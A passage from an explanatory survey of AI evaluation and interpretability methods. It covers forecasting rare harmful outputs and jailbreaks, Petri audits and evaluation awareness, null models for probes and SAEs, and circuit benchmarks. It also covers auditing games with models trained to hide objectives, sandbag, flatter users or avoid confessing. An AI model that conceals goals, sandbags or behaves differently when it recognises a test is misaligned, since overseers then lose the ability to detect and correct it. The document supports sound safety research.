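| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They generated up to 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. On average, the forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest ten, was wrong by 2.4 orders of magnitude. They also report that 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the 1.7 average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average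 of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, so a single forecast can be badly wrong.

Underestimating the probability of a rare behaviour gives false reassurance, while overestimating it may delay a release. The forecasting method still underestimated the highest probability in 34% of forecasts, though the simpler method did so in 72%.

Even if no query is especially dangerous, many small risks can add up. If users send $n$ queries and each gets one response, the probability of at least one failure is

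$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Forecasts of this risk made from 1,000 queries were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

Jones and colleagues also tried the method on multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and similar actions, with 100,000 system prompts. On questions where no system prompt in the evaluation had made the bad answer more likely than not, the method's forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. Its advantage was smaller here. Answers to such questions also may not match what a model does in open-ended tasks.

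A forecast can guide a search. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose between two models for generating test queries, one of which cost 10 to 100 times as much per query. Choosing by forecast gave the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the choice made a difference of more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

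The forecast assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the evaluation, and that the ten highest scores already follow the pattern of the extreme ones. If one query in 50,000 works through a different mechanism, 1,000 queries will probably show no sign of it. The researchers did not test what happens when the distribution changes, and they note that real attackers adapt their queries. Their largest test extended the forecast by about three orders of magnitude, much less than the increase from 1,000 evaluation queries to billions in use.

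*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable predictions of the worst risk on unseen queries, but with a much smaller extrapolation. The researchers took 309 harmful requests with 25 paraphrases each, put a random 30% of the 7,725 queries in the evaluation set, and made predictions about the rest, a set little more than twice as large. A random split would also put paraphrases of nearly every request in both sets, so the test measures generalisation to new wordings more than to new requests.

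### What evaluators claim for a clean result

Evaluators who publish these tools generally make modest claims about them. Anthropic says that Petri "is not a substitute for careful human review" and that the tool's judge may miss subtle misalignment. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models, since many seeds aren't designed to elicit the behaviour being scored. A low average may just reflect the choice of seeds. In its summary of the forecasting work, Anthropic warns that a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get past a model's safeguards, could fail thousands of times in an evaluation and then succeed after perhaps a million attempts in real use.

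Clean results are also less reassuring when a model recognises the test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that this "risks overestimating safety". The update added a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and the researchers revised many seeds. These changes reduced evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%, as measured by judges reading the transcripts. However, several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. After reading those transcripts, the researchers concluded that this was probably because the opportunities to misbehave now came later, among ordinary material, and some models missed them. A lower score could mean that a model noticed an opportunity and didn't take it, or that it never noticed one.

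Evaluators are also moving the tests closer to real use. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* runs audits inside the software that people use to run coding agents, with its real system prompt and tools. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The score on their measure of how well audit transcripts pass for real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of cheating on the coding tasks did not change significantly. The less realistic audits therefore seem to have given a roughly accurate rate for this behaviour at least, though even the improved transcripts were often still recognisable as tests.

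## How do researchers check that a heuristic is not finding patterns in noise?

A search that scores thousands of candidates will give some of them high scores by luck. Bennett, Baird and colleagues demonstrated this in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009) by putting a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest in each of 8,064 voxels, the small blocks that make up the scan. The signal differed significantly in sixteen voxels, several of which formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

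The threshold for significance was p < 0.001. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect, so about 1 in 1,000 voxels will pass this threshold by chance, or about eight in the salmon. Sixteen is not very surprising either, because noise in neighbouring voxels is correlated, so false positives tend to come in groups. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxels were significant, even at a much more lenient threshold.

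### Correcting for the number of tests

Suppose researchers test 1,024 attention heads at p < 0.05, and none of the heads has any effect. They should expect 0.05 × 1,024, or about 51, false positives. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests:

$$\frac{0.05}{1{,}024} \approx 0.00005$$

With this threshold, the probability of at least one false positive in the whole search is at most 5%. Statisticians call this probability the family-wise error rate.

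A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the hits. Suppose 20 of the heads matter and all 20 pass the test. Without correction, about 50 of the others pass too, so more than two thirds of the hits are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th value is at most *k* × 0.05/1,024, and accepts the first *k* heads. If it accepts 20 heads, the threshold for the last one is about 0.001, which is 20 times as high as Bonferroni's.

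In the journal version of the salmon study, Bennett and colleagues note that Bonferroni correction may be too strict for brain scans. Neighbouring voxels carry overlapping information, so there are fewer independent tests than voxels. The same is true of neurons with correlated activations. Strict thresholds also lead readers to treat everything below them as zero. *Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows a standard brain image with activity in a single region on the right side. The full results had weaker activity in many other places and were much more symmetrical between the two sides. The paper recommends fading weaker results instead of hiding them.

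Correcting for the number of tests does not correct overestimated effect sizes. If researchers pick the 20 heads with the largest measured effects, they will tend to pick heads whose effects were overestimated by chance, so the average measured effect of those 20 is too high. Bennett and colleagues describe this as a separate error, and mention that researchers can use a lenient threshold to choose a region if they then test it on independent data. Researchers using a search heuristic can do the same by choosing 20 heads with one half of their prompts and testing only those 20 on the other half. The Bonferroni threshold for 20 tests is 0.0025, about fifty times more lenient than the threshold for all 1,024 heads.

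### A random network with an apparent sense of sentiment

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the salmon experiment with the language model BERT. The researchers gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. They then looked for correlations between its activations and whether each review was positive or negative. Several activation patterns correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

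The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they don't expect the individual correlations to survive a correction. They call this the easy case. The probe's success is harder to dismiss because it may not be luck. Even an untrained network's activations carry information about its input, so a probe can learn from labelled reviews to tell "awful" from "wonderful" using information that comes from the words rather than from anything the network has learned.

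The paper distinguishes four ways an interpretability finding can fail. The first is estimation error, where a different sample of sentences or a different random seed would have given another result. The second is misspecification, where even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as with the neuron whose best label among 15 billion had an IoU of only 0.10. The third is non-identifiability, where incompatible explanations fit equally well, as with the two neuron labels that differed only for ball pits in dining rooms. Fourth, researchers may measure something other than what they claim, for instance by showing that a probe can read sentiment and concluding that the network computes it.

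More data and a correction for multiple tests reduce estimation error. A comparison with a random network reveals many cases where the measurement does not match the claim. None of these methods helps much when several explanations fit equally well, which the researchers consider the deeper problem.

### Testing against networks with random weights

Testing a method on a model with random weights has been a standard check since 2018, when Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps this way. These maps highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter most to a model's prediction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that the maps could still look plausible after the researchers randomised the weights. A map that looks the same whether or not the model has learned anything can't be good evidence of what it has learned.

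The paper turns this check into a test. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and record a score $T_{\text{obs}}$, such as a probe's accuracy. They apply the same method to $B$ null models, for example copies of the network with random weights, and count how many score at least as high:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{T_{\text{null}} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained network's score, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If three of them match it, the p-value is 4/21, or about 0.19.

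The researchers ran this test on three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks each time. For sentiment in film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, because much of it is already present in the word embeddings, the vectors that represent each word piece before the first layer, and it survives a pass through random layers.

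The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. Here the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. This fell to about 38% after the random layers and rose slightly after the trained ones. The clear gap between the two is evidence that the trained layers contribute something, but most of the location information was already in the embeddings. A researcher who compared the probe only with guessing would have attributed that information to the later layers.

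The number of random networks used as null models matters when researchers run many tests, because the smallest possible p-value with *B* networks is 1/(*B* + 1). With 100 networks, no p-value can be below 0.0099. To reach the Bonferroni threshold for 1,024 heads, researchers would need 20,479 networks. They can avoid this by recording the highest score of any head in each random network and comparing the trained network's heads with those maxima. This accounts for the number of heads searched, and 20 random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, provided that scores for different heads are on a common scale.

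The same reasoning applies to circuits, which researchers usually check by disabling everything outside the circuit and measuring how well the remaining parts reproduce the model's output. A high score alone is weak evidence if, for example, most random circuits of the same size would score nearly as well. In 2024, Shi and colleagues added hypothesis tests to such checks, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes their work as the closest existing version of its own proposal.

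### Control tasks for probes

A powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself, with the activations serving only to identify the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how far this happens. They trained probes to label words with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. If "dog" gets the label for a past-tense verb, it has that label in every sentence. No rule of grammar predicts these labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. The selectivity of a probe is the difference between its two accuracies:

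$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer, which can learn more complex rules, reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Its extra tenth of a point on the real task is therefore poor evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech in a form the linear probe could not read. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on parts of speech by a tenth of a point. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

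Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Hewitt and Liang trained linear probes on both of ELMo's upper layers and on an untrained network that received the same word vectors:

| Source of the activations | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

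A probe on the second layer is barely more accurate than one on an untrained network, but the control task shows that individual words are harder to identify from the second layer. Since the probe does about as well with less access to word identity, it must be getting more from something else, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is what the layer has learned about language. A researcher who used only random weights as a control might instead conclude that the layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

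Other researchers have questioned control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task. The ideal solution to the control task is therefore pure memorisation, unlike the task it is meant to match. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe built from prompts reached 74.48% on a control task, which gave it the lowest selectivity of the probes in the study. Other tests in the paper had suggested it was the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that random labels rule out any help from the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly one can describe the labels given the activations, which counts the effort of memorising against the probe.

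A control also has to target the shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching with a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting how early a state comes. One control gives every state at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. If the real probe beats this control, it is using more than position. Another control shuffles the true labels among states at the same position, so that position doesn't help to tell them apart. All 50 main probes beat this second control. Their average advantage was 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, measured in AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen success above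 a randomly chosen failure.

### SAE features from random transformers

SAEs have no labels to shuffle, so researchers compare them with SAEs trained on random networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In another they kept the trained embeddings and randomized the other weights, and in a third they used the model as it was before training. They also ran the trained model on noise, replacing each word's vector with a new random one every time the word appeared.

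A language model wrote explanations for 100 features from each SAE. It then read each explanation alongside new examples with some words marked, and judged whether the marked words activated the feature. For the largest Pythia model, explanations of features from random networks scored about as well as those of features from the trained network. Explanations for the trained network running on noise scored near chance, so the scoring can detect some kinds of nonsense.

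Features from the trained and random models differed in how widely their activation spread across word pieces. Heap and colleagues measured this by calculating the entropy of each feature's activation over distinct word pieces, which is zero if the feature responds to only one and rises as the activation spreads over more. A feature that responded equally to eight word pieces would have an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained model but stayed low in the random models, whose features tend to respond to one or a few word pieces. Such features are easy to explain because a description like "the word 'Tuesday'" can be completely accurate, which may be why they score so well.

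Heap and colleagues say that a high average score does not show that SAE features reflect learned computation, but they do not conclude that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. They tested only Pythia models, mostly with one body of text and one model writing the explanations.

Earlier findings seem to conflict with this result. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that explanation scores distinguished trained single-layer models from random ones. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random networks in their smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that in text, a rare word often corresponds to a rare concept, so an SAE on a random language model can pick up meaningful features from the words alone.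 A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare or correspond to any single input. If this explanation is right, random networks are a stronger null model for language than for chess.

### Would the search find the same neurons again?

A result can beat a random network and still depend on which examples the researchers happened to use. In 2025, Gao and colleagues reported a small set of neurons linked to hallucination, a model's tendency to state false things as fact. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, and a medical version of it. They asked each model every question ten times and kept only the questions it got right every time or never. They then trained a probe on the activations of 348,160 neurons to tell these two groups apart.

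The probe used an L1 penalty, which is based on the sum of the absolute weights and pushes most of them to zero. In Gemma, it kept between four and ten neurons, depending on the run and the set of questions. On biomedical questions, eight neurons gave an AUROC of 0.974, where guessing gives 0.5. These neurons help to predict hallucination, but when several neurons carry the same information, an L1 penalty can make the selection among them almost arbitrary. Suppose two neurons always have identical activations and the probe needs a total weight of 1. The L1 penalty is 1 whether all the weight is on one neuron or split equally between them. An L2 penalty uses squared weights instead, so splitting the weight equally reduces the penalty from 1 to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and the probe uses both neurons.

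Cavus and colleagues propose five checks. Three of them need only the original data:

- For each chosen neuron, look for another that the probe did not choose but whose activation has a correlation above 0.7 with it, in either direction. If more than about 30% of the chosen neurons have such a partner, the choice may be arbitrary.
- Repeat the search on at least five bootstrap samples, which researchers make by drawing examples from the data at random with replacement. Compare the resulting sets of neurons by Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of nine that share six score 6/12, or 0.5. An average below 0.7 is a warning.
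- Train the probe again with an L2 penalty and take the same number of top neurons. Less than 50% overlap with the original set is a warning.

Gemma's neurons failed all three of these checks on every set of questions. The trivia figures come from a repeat run, in which the probe kept ten neurons instead of nine:

| Questions | Neurons with a close partner | Average Jaccard similarity | Overlap with L2 |
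|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 7 of 10 | 0.47 | 10% |
| Biomedical | 8 of 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Web searches | 4 of 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

The fourth check compares interventions on the chosen neurons with interventions on random neurons from the same layers. When Cavus and colleagues suppressed nine neurons in Gemma, its accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. They report p < 0.001 and conclude that the effect goes beyond the random baseline, but the p-value comes from comparing the suppressed model with the unchanged one. Suppressing random neurons lowered accuracy to 48.2%, so more than half of the fall might have happened with any neurons from those layers. They also suggest a stricter comparison, with neurons that correlate strongly with the chosen ones, but have not yet run it.

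The fifth check repeats the search on other data and models. The trivia and biomedical searches shared four neurons, the trivia and web searches shared one, and the biomedical and web searches shared none. Yet a probe trained on trivia reached an AUROC of 0.868 on the biomedical questions. A probe can therefore transfer well to questions on which a new search would pick mostly different neurons. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the signal is real but that the named neurons represent larger correlated groups. They describe their thresholds as rough guidelines, and they used only five bootstrap samples.

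### How interventions can mislead

An intervention usually gives stronger evidence than a correlation, but it may put the model into a state it never reaches by itself. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues described how this can happen in subspace patching, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* summarises the problem as activating an alternate pathway.

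Suppose a model names a city's country by calculating $y = c + 2b$, answering "Spain" if $y$ is positive and "China" if it is negative. The number $c$ is +1 for Barcelona and −1 for Beijing, and $b$ is 0 for every city. A third number, $a$, is also +1 for Barcelona and −1 for Beijing, but no later part of the model uses it. The model's ordinary answers therefore depend only on $c$.

Researchers who don't know this examine a component that holds $(a, b)$. It is (1, 0) for Barcelona and (−1, 0) for Beijing. They patch along the diagonal direction (1, 1), removing Barcelona's part along it, (0.5, 0.5), and adding Beijing's part, (−0.5, −0.5):

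$$(1, 0) - (0.5, 0.5) + (-0.5, -0.5) = (0, -1)$$

Now $b$ is −1, so $y = 1 - 2 = -1$ and the model answers "China". The researchers changed the answer by switching on a pathway that is dormant for every real city, so they could wrongly conclude that they have found the direction that stores the country. They can catch the mistake by patching the whole component, which replaces (1, 0) with (−1, 0) and leaves $b$ at zero and the answer at "Spain".

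The opposite error happens when a component matters but disabling it has no effect. Other parts of the network take over from the missing one, which McGrath and colleagues named the hydra effect in 2023. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple example. Two components, A and B, each copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Disabling either one alone changes nothing, because the other still carries the input. A researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although disabling both breaks the model.

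Nor does the usual test of a circuit settle which components are involved. A alone, B alone, and the two together all reproduce the model's output on ordinary inputs. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the pair, which is the correct answer, and leaves a tie between the other two. The researchers break the tie by forcing one component to 1 while the input is 0:

| | Ordinary inputs | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
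|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | Output equals input | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | Output equals input | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | Output equals input | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | Output equals input | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both components matches the model in every column. In this example, the researchers knew which interventions would tell the candidate circuits apart. But in a large network, backup pathways may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal them.

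In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm that the network might be using, then search for a map from the algorithm's variables to parts of the network's activations. They swap those parts between inputs and count how often the output changes as the algorithm predicts. A high score does not by itself show that the network implements the algorithm, because Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, in general, existing methods of this kind can produce explanations even for random networks. As with powerful probes, a flexible enough map can perform much of the algorithm's computation itself. Also in 2025, Méloux and colleagues searched small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour. They too found explanations of random networks.

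### Choosing a null model for the claim

A null model tests a claim only if it removes the property in question and keeps the other things that could produce the same score. Random weights remove everything the network has learned, which makes them suitable for claims about learning and too weak for most claims about particular neurons. Several alternatives test narrower claims:

| Claim | Comparison | What could still be wrong |
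|---|---|---|
| The score is higher than luck would give | Shuffled labels, corrected for the number of tests | The information may come from the input alone |
| Training produced the structure | Same network with random weights | The model may not use it |
| The layers add to what the embeddings hold | Random layers with trained embeddings | The model may not use the addition |
| The probe has not just memorised words | Control task | It may read a correlated property |
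| Individual neurons are special | Random rotation of the activations | Other neurons may do equally well |
| These neurons control the behaviour | Same intervention on correlated neurons | A backup pathway may do so too |

A random rotation mixes the neurons together without losing any information, so a linear probe can do equally well before and after it. If single neurons predict a property just as well after the rotation, the original neurons had no special role.

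The choice of baseline affects what an overlap between hallucination neurons can show. Cavus and colleagues compared the four neurons shared by the trivia and biomedical searches with the overlap expected from two random draws from 348,160 neurons, which is about 0.0002 neurons on average, and got a p-value of about 2 × 10<sup>−17</sup>. This rules out random draws, but a probe may favour certain neurons for any task, perhaps because their activations vary more than those of other neurons. To test whether the shared neurons are specific to hallucination, researchers could run the same search for an unrelated property and check whether it returns the same neurons.

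Many of these comparisons take little computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that rotating activations, randomising one part of a network or shuffling labels needs at most one extra forward pass. The paper also exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. Researchers can therefore use a heuristic that fails a null test to choose what to examine next, though a ranking that is similar on a random network is unlikely to save them many tests. To claim that a candidate is real, they need data they did not use to choose it.

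## How well do heuristics perform when the answer is known?

Comparing a heuristic's results with those from a random network can reveal false positives. Researchers can measure how often the heuristic misses something only if they already know the right answer. They rarely do for an ordinary model, so they use planted models, which are built or trained to contain a particular mechanism, behaviour or goal. They can then run a search method on the model, or give the model to investigators who don't know what it contains, and check the findings against what they planted.

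### Recall, enrichment and tests saved

Suppose that 10 of a model's 1,000 components matter for some behaviour. A heuristic flags 80% of the components that matter (its sensitivity) and 5% of those that don't (its false-alarm rate). On average, this gives:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matters | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Does not matter | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |

Only 8 of about 57 flagged components matter, so a flag is right 14% of the time. A component chosen at random matters 1% of the time, which gives the heuristic an enrichment (the ratio of these two rates) of about fourteen. The heuristic is therefore useful for choosing which components to test, but a flag isn't enough to conclude that a component matters.

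The 14% depends on how common the real cases are. If 100 of the 1,000 components mattered, the same heuristic would be right 64% of the time. If only one did, it would be right less than 2% of the time.

When a heuristic ranks candidates instead of flagging them, researchers can measure recall among the top *k*:

$$\text{recall at } k = \frac{\text{real cases among the top } k}{\text{all real cases}}$$

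Recall at *k* measures the share of real cases a researcher will find with *k* tests. A related measure is the number of tests saved compared with random order. In the example, finding eight of the ten real cases would take about 728 tests on average in random order, but at most about 57 with the heuristic. The other two are among the 942 unflagged components, so finding all ten takes about 690 tests with the heuristic and 910 without it, a reduction of only about a quarter. The researcher also wouldn't know that there were ten, and could be sure of having found them all only after testing every component.

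Scoring takes computation, so a fair comparison divides the number of real cases found by the total computation used. If scoring takes as much computation as 20 tests, the heuristic finds 8 real cases using the equivalent of 77 tests in total, or about one per ten tests, compared with one per hundred for random testing.

### Networks with a circuit built in

Researchers can get a network with a known circuit by compiling it from a program. The tool Tracr does this for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. But most of the weights in a compiled network are zero, and a search method might succeed on it only for that reason.

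In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits. Of these circuits, 85 came from compiled programs and one was a simplified version of the hand-made circuit for identifying indirect objects. The researchers assigned each step of a circuit's algorithm to a component of the network. During training, they replaced that component's activation with its value from another input, made the same replacement in the algorithm, and penalised the network if the two outputs differed.

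This is not enough, because components without an assigned step can still affect the output. Suppose the algorithm computes 3*x* + 2, and the component meant to hold 3*x* does so. Two others hold *x* and −*x*, and the network adds all three to 2. The answers are correct because the extra values cancel, and swapping the intended component has exactly the predicted effect. But if *x* is 1, replacing the value in the component that holds *x* with 4 changes the output from 5 to 8. The researchers therefore also swapped components that had no assigned step and penalised any change in the output.

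Even so, the researchers acknowledge that the circuits used as the answer key may not be entirely correct. When they set components to zero instead of swapping their values, some components outside the circuits also affected the output. They note, however, that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

They compared five search methods on 16 of the models using the AUROC for edges, which measures how well a method ranks the circuit's edges above the rest. AUROC does not account for how rare the real cases are, so the heuristic in the example above would score 0.875 even though six out of seven of its flags are wrong.

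ACDC, which patches the edges, and a version of attribution patching that uses integrated gradients did best, with no statistically significant difference between them. Plain attribution patching did poorly. Syed and colleagues had found the opposite on two hand-made circuits. Those circuits may contain mistakes, but the networks with planted circuits have a flaw too. Their gradients were very small, possibly because the researchers had trained them until they passed every check perfectly. Plain attribution patching may therefore have failed because of how the circuits were planted, which would not be a problem in an ordinary model.

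### Scoring circuits without an answer key

In *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared search methods on four ordinary language models and one they trained to contain a known circuit. The tasks were identifying indirect objects, doing two-digit arithmetic and answering two kinds of multiple-choice question.

Nobody knows the true circuits of the ordinary models, so recall is impossible to calculate. The benchmark instead tests how well a proposed circuit $C$ works alone. Researchers keep the circuit's activations, replace everything else with its values from a contrasting prompt, and measure $m$, how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the contrasting one. They compare this with the full model $N$ and with a model in which they have replaced everything, written $\varnothing$:

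$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

If the full model scores 4, the fully replaced model scores −4 and the circuit scores 3, then $f$ is 7/8. A value of 1 means the circuit matches the full model. The researchers calculate $f$ for circuits of many sizes, starting with the top 0.1% of edges, and take the average distance from 1, so a perfect score is 0.

The table shows this distance for the indirect-object task in three models. The last column is the AUROC for the known circuit, where higher is better:

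| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Attribution patching of edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| The same, integrated over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| The same, integrated over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | 0.28 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

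Attribution patching beats random scores by a wide margin. Mueller and colleagues found that the version integrated over inputs did best on average across all tasks, though several others came close. Information flow routes, which measure without any intervention how similar one component's output is to another's input, did much worse on these three models.

Exact patching did surprisingly poorly, given that the other methods only estimate its results. The researchers suggest this is because it was slow, so they ran it on fewer examples. It also measures each edge alone, which may not predict what happens when many edges are replaced together. Neither explanation obviously accounts for an AUROC of 0.28 on the known circuit. Reversing the ranking would give 0.72, so the method seems to have systematically ranked edges the wrong way round.

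The two ways of grading the methods also disagree. Information flow routes did slightly worse than random scores on Gemma-2, but on the known circuit they matched integration over inputs, the method that did best on average. One known circuit is not enough to tell which grading is right. Random scores got 0.44 on that circuit, where 0.5 is expected, so differences of a few hundredths may mean nothing.

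Later in 2025, three teams submitted eight more methods for finding circuits to a competition based on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that two strategies worked well. One averaged the scores from several methods. The other included a filter that repeatedly resampled the training examples and discarded edges whose estimated effect kept switching between positive and negative.

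The best distance on GPT-2's indirect-object task was already 0.02, which left little room for improvement. The average of $f$ itself improved more, from 1.85 for integration over inputs to 2.43 for the best combination, compared with 2.30 for exact patching. A value above 1 means that the circuits' outputs favor the right answer more strongly than the full model's do, because the circuits leave out components that work against it. Such a circuit shows what helps the model answer correctly but does not describe everything the model does.

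The gains were also uneven. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, the submission with the edge filter had a distance of 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain attribution patching. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method was clearly best. They did not compare how much computation the methods used, so their results can't show which one finds the most for a given amount of computation.

### Finding a concept inside an activation

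A second part of the benchmark tests methods that look for a particular concept, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. Researchers replace the part of the activation that supposedly holds the 1 with the same part of the activation for 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If they have found the right part, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

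Distributed alignment search, which uses a hypothesised algorithm to learn the directions to swap, scored 54% for the carried 1 in Llama-3.1, averaged over layers. Selected neurons scored 47%, and selected SAE features scored 38%. In Gemma-2, all three scored between 31% and 33%. Mueller and colleagues conclude from the whole set of tasks that SAE features are no better than neurons for this purpose. The researchers selected both with the same supervised procedure, so the test favours neither.

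One team in the competition added non-linear functions to distributed alignment search. This raised the score for locating the concept of a city's country in Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70%. Such a flexible method may compute the concept on its own instead of finding it in the model, so Arad and colleagues call for further controls before anyone treats the higher score as better localisation.

### Auditing games

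In an auditing game, investigators try to discover what somebody has planted in a model. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) introduced the best-known example. The model being audited has a hidden objective to get high scores from reward models, the systems that rate a language model's responses during training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the target acquired this motivation. Its training text included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These included a liking for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal why. An investigator who notices chocolate in every recipe has found a symptom, but must find the motivation behind it to win.

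*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams succeeded. With only four teams, that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%, even if the teams were comparable. The same people also can't play the game again once they know the answer. In a later game about sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, investigators could not identify the sandbagging models from their responses alone.

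### Tools that work alone but don't help an investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which they can run as often as they like. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, either with examples of evasive answers alone or with a penalty for confessing as well. Combining these options produced 56 models.

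The agent investigates a model until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten predictions. It succeeds if any of them matches the planted behaviour, so an agent that listed ten common kinds of misbehaviour would sometimes succeed without learning anything about the target. All 56 targets have a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report one in an ordinary model. Comparisons between tools are more reliable, because lucky guesses help the agent with any tool.

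The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. Some of the average success rates were:

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, many prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, many prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, many prompts | 51.6% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

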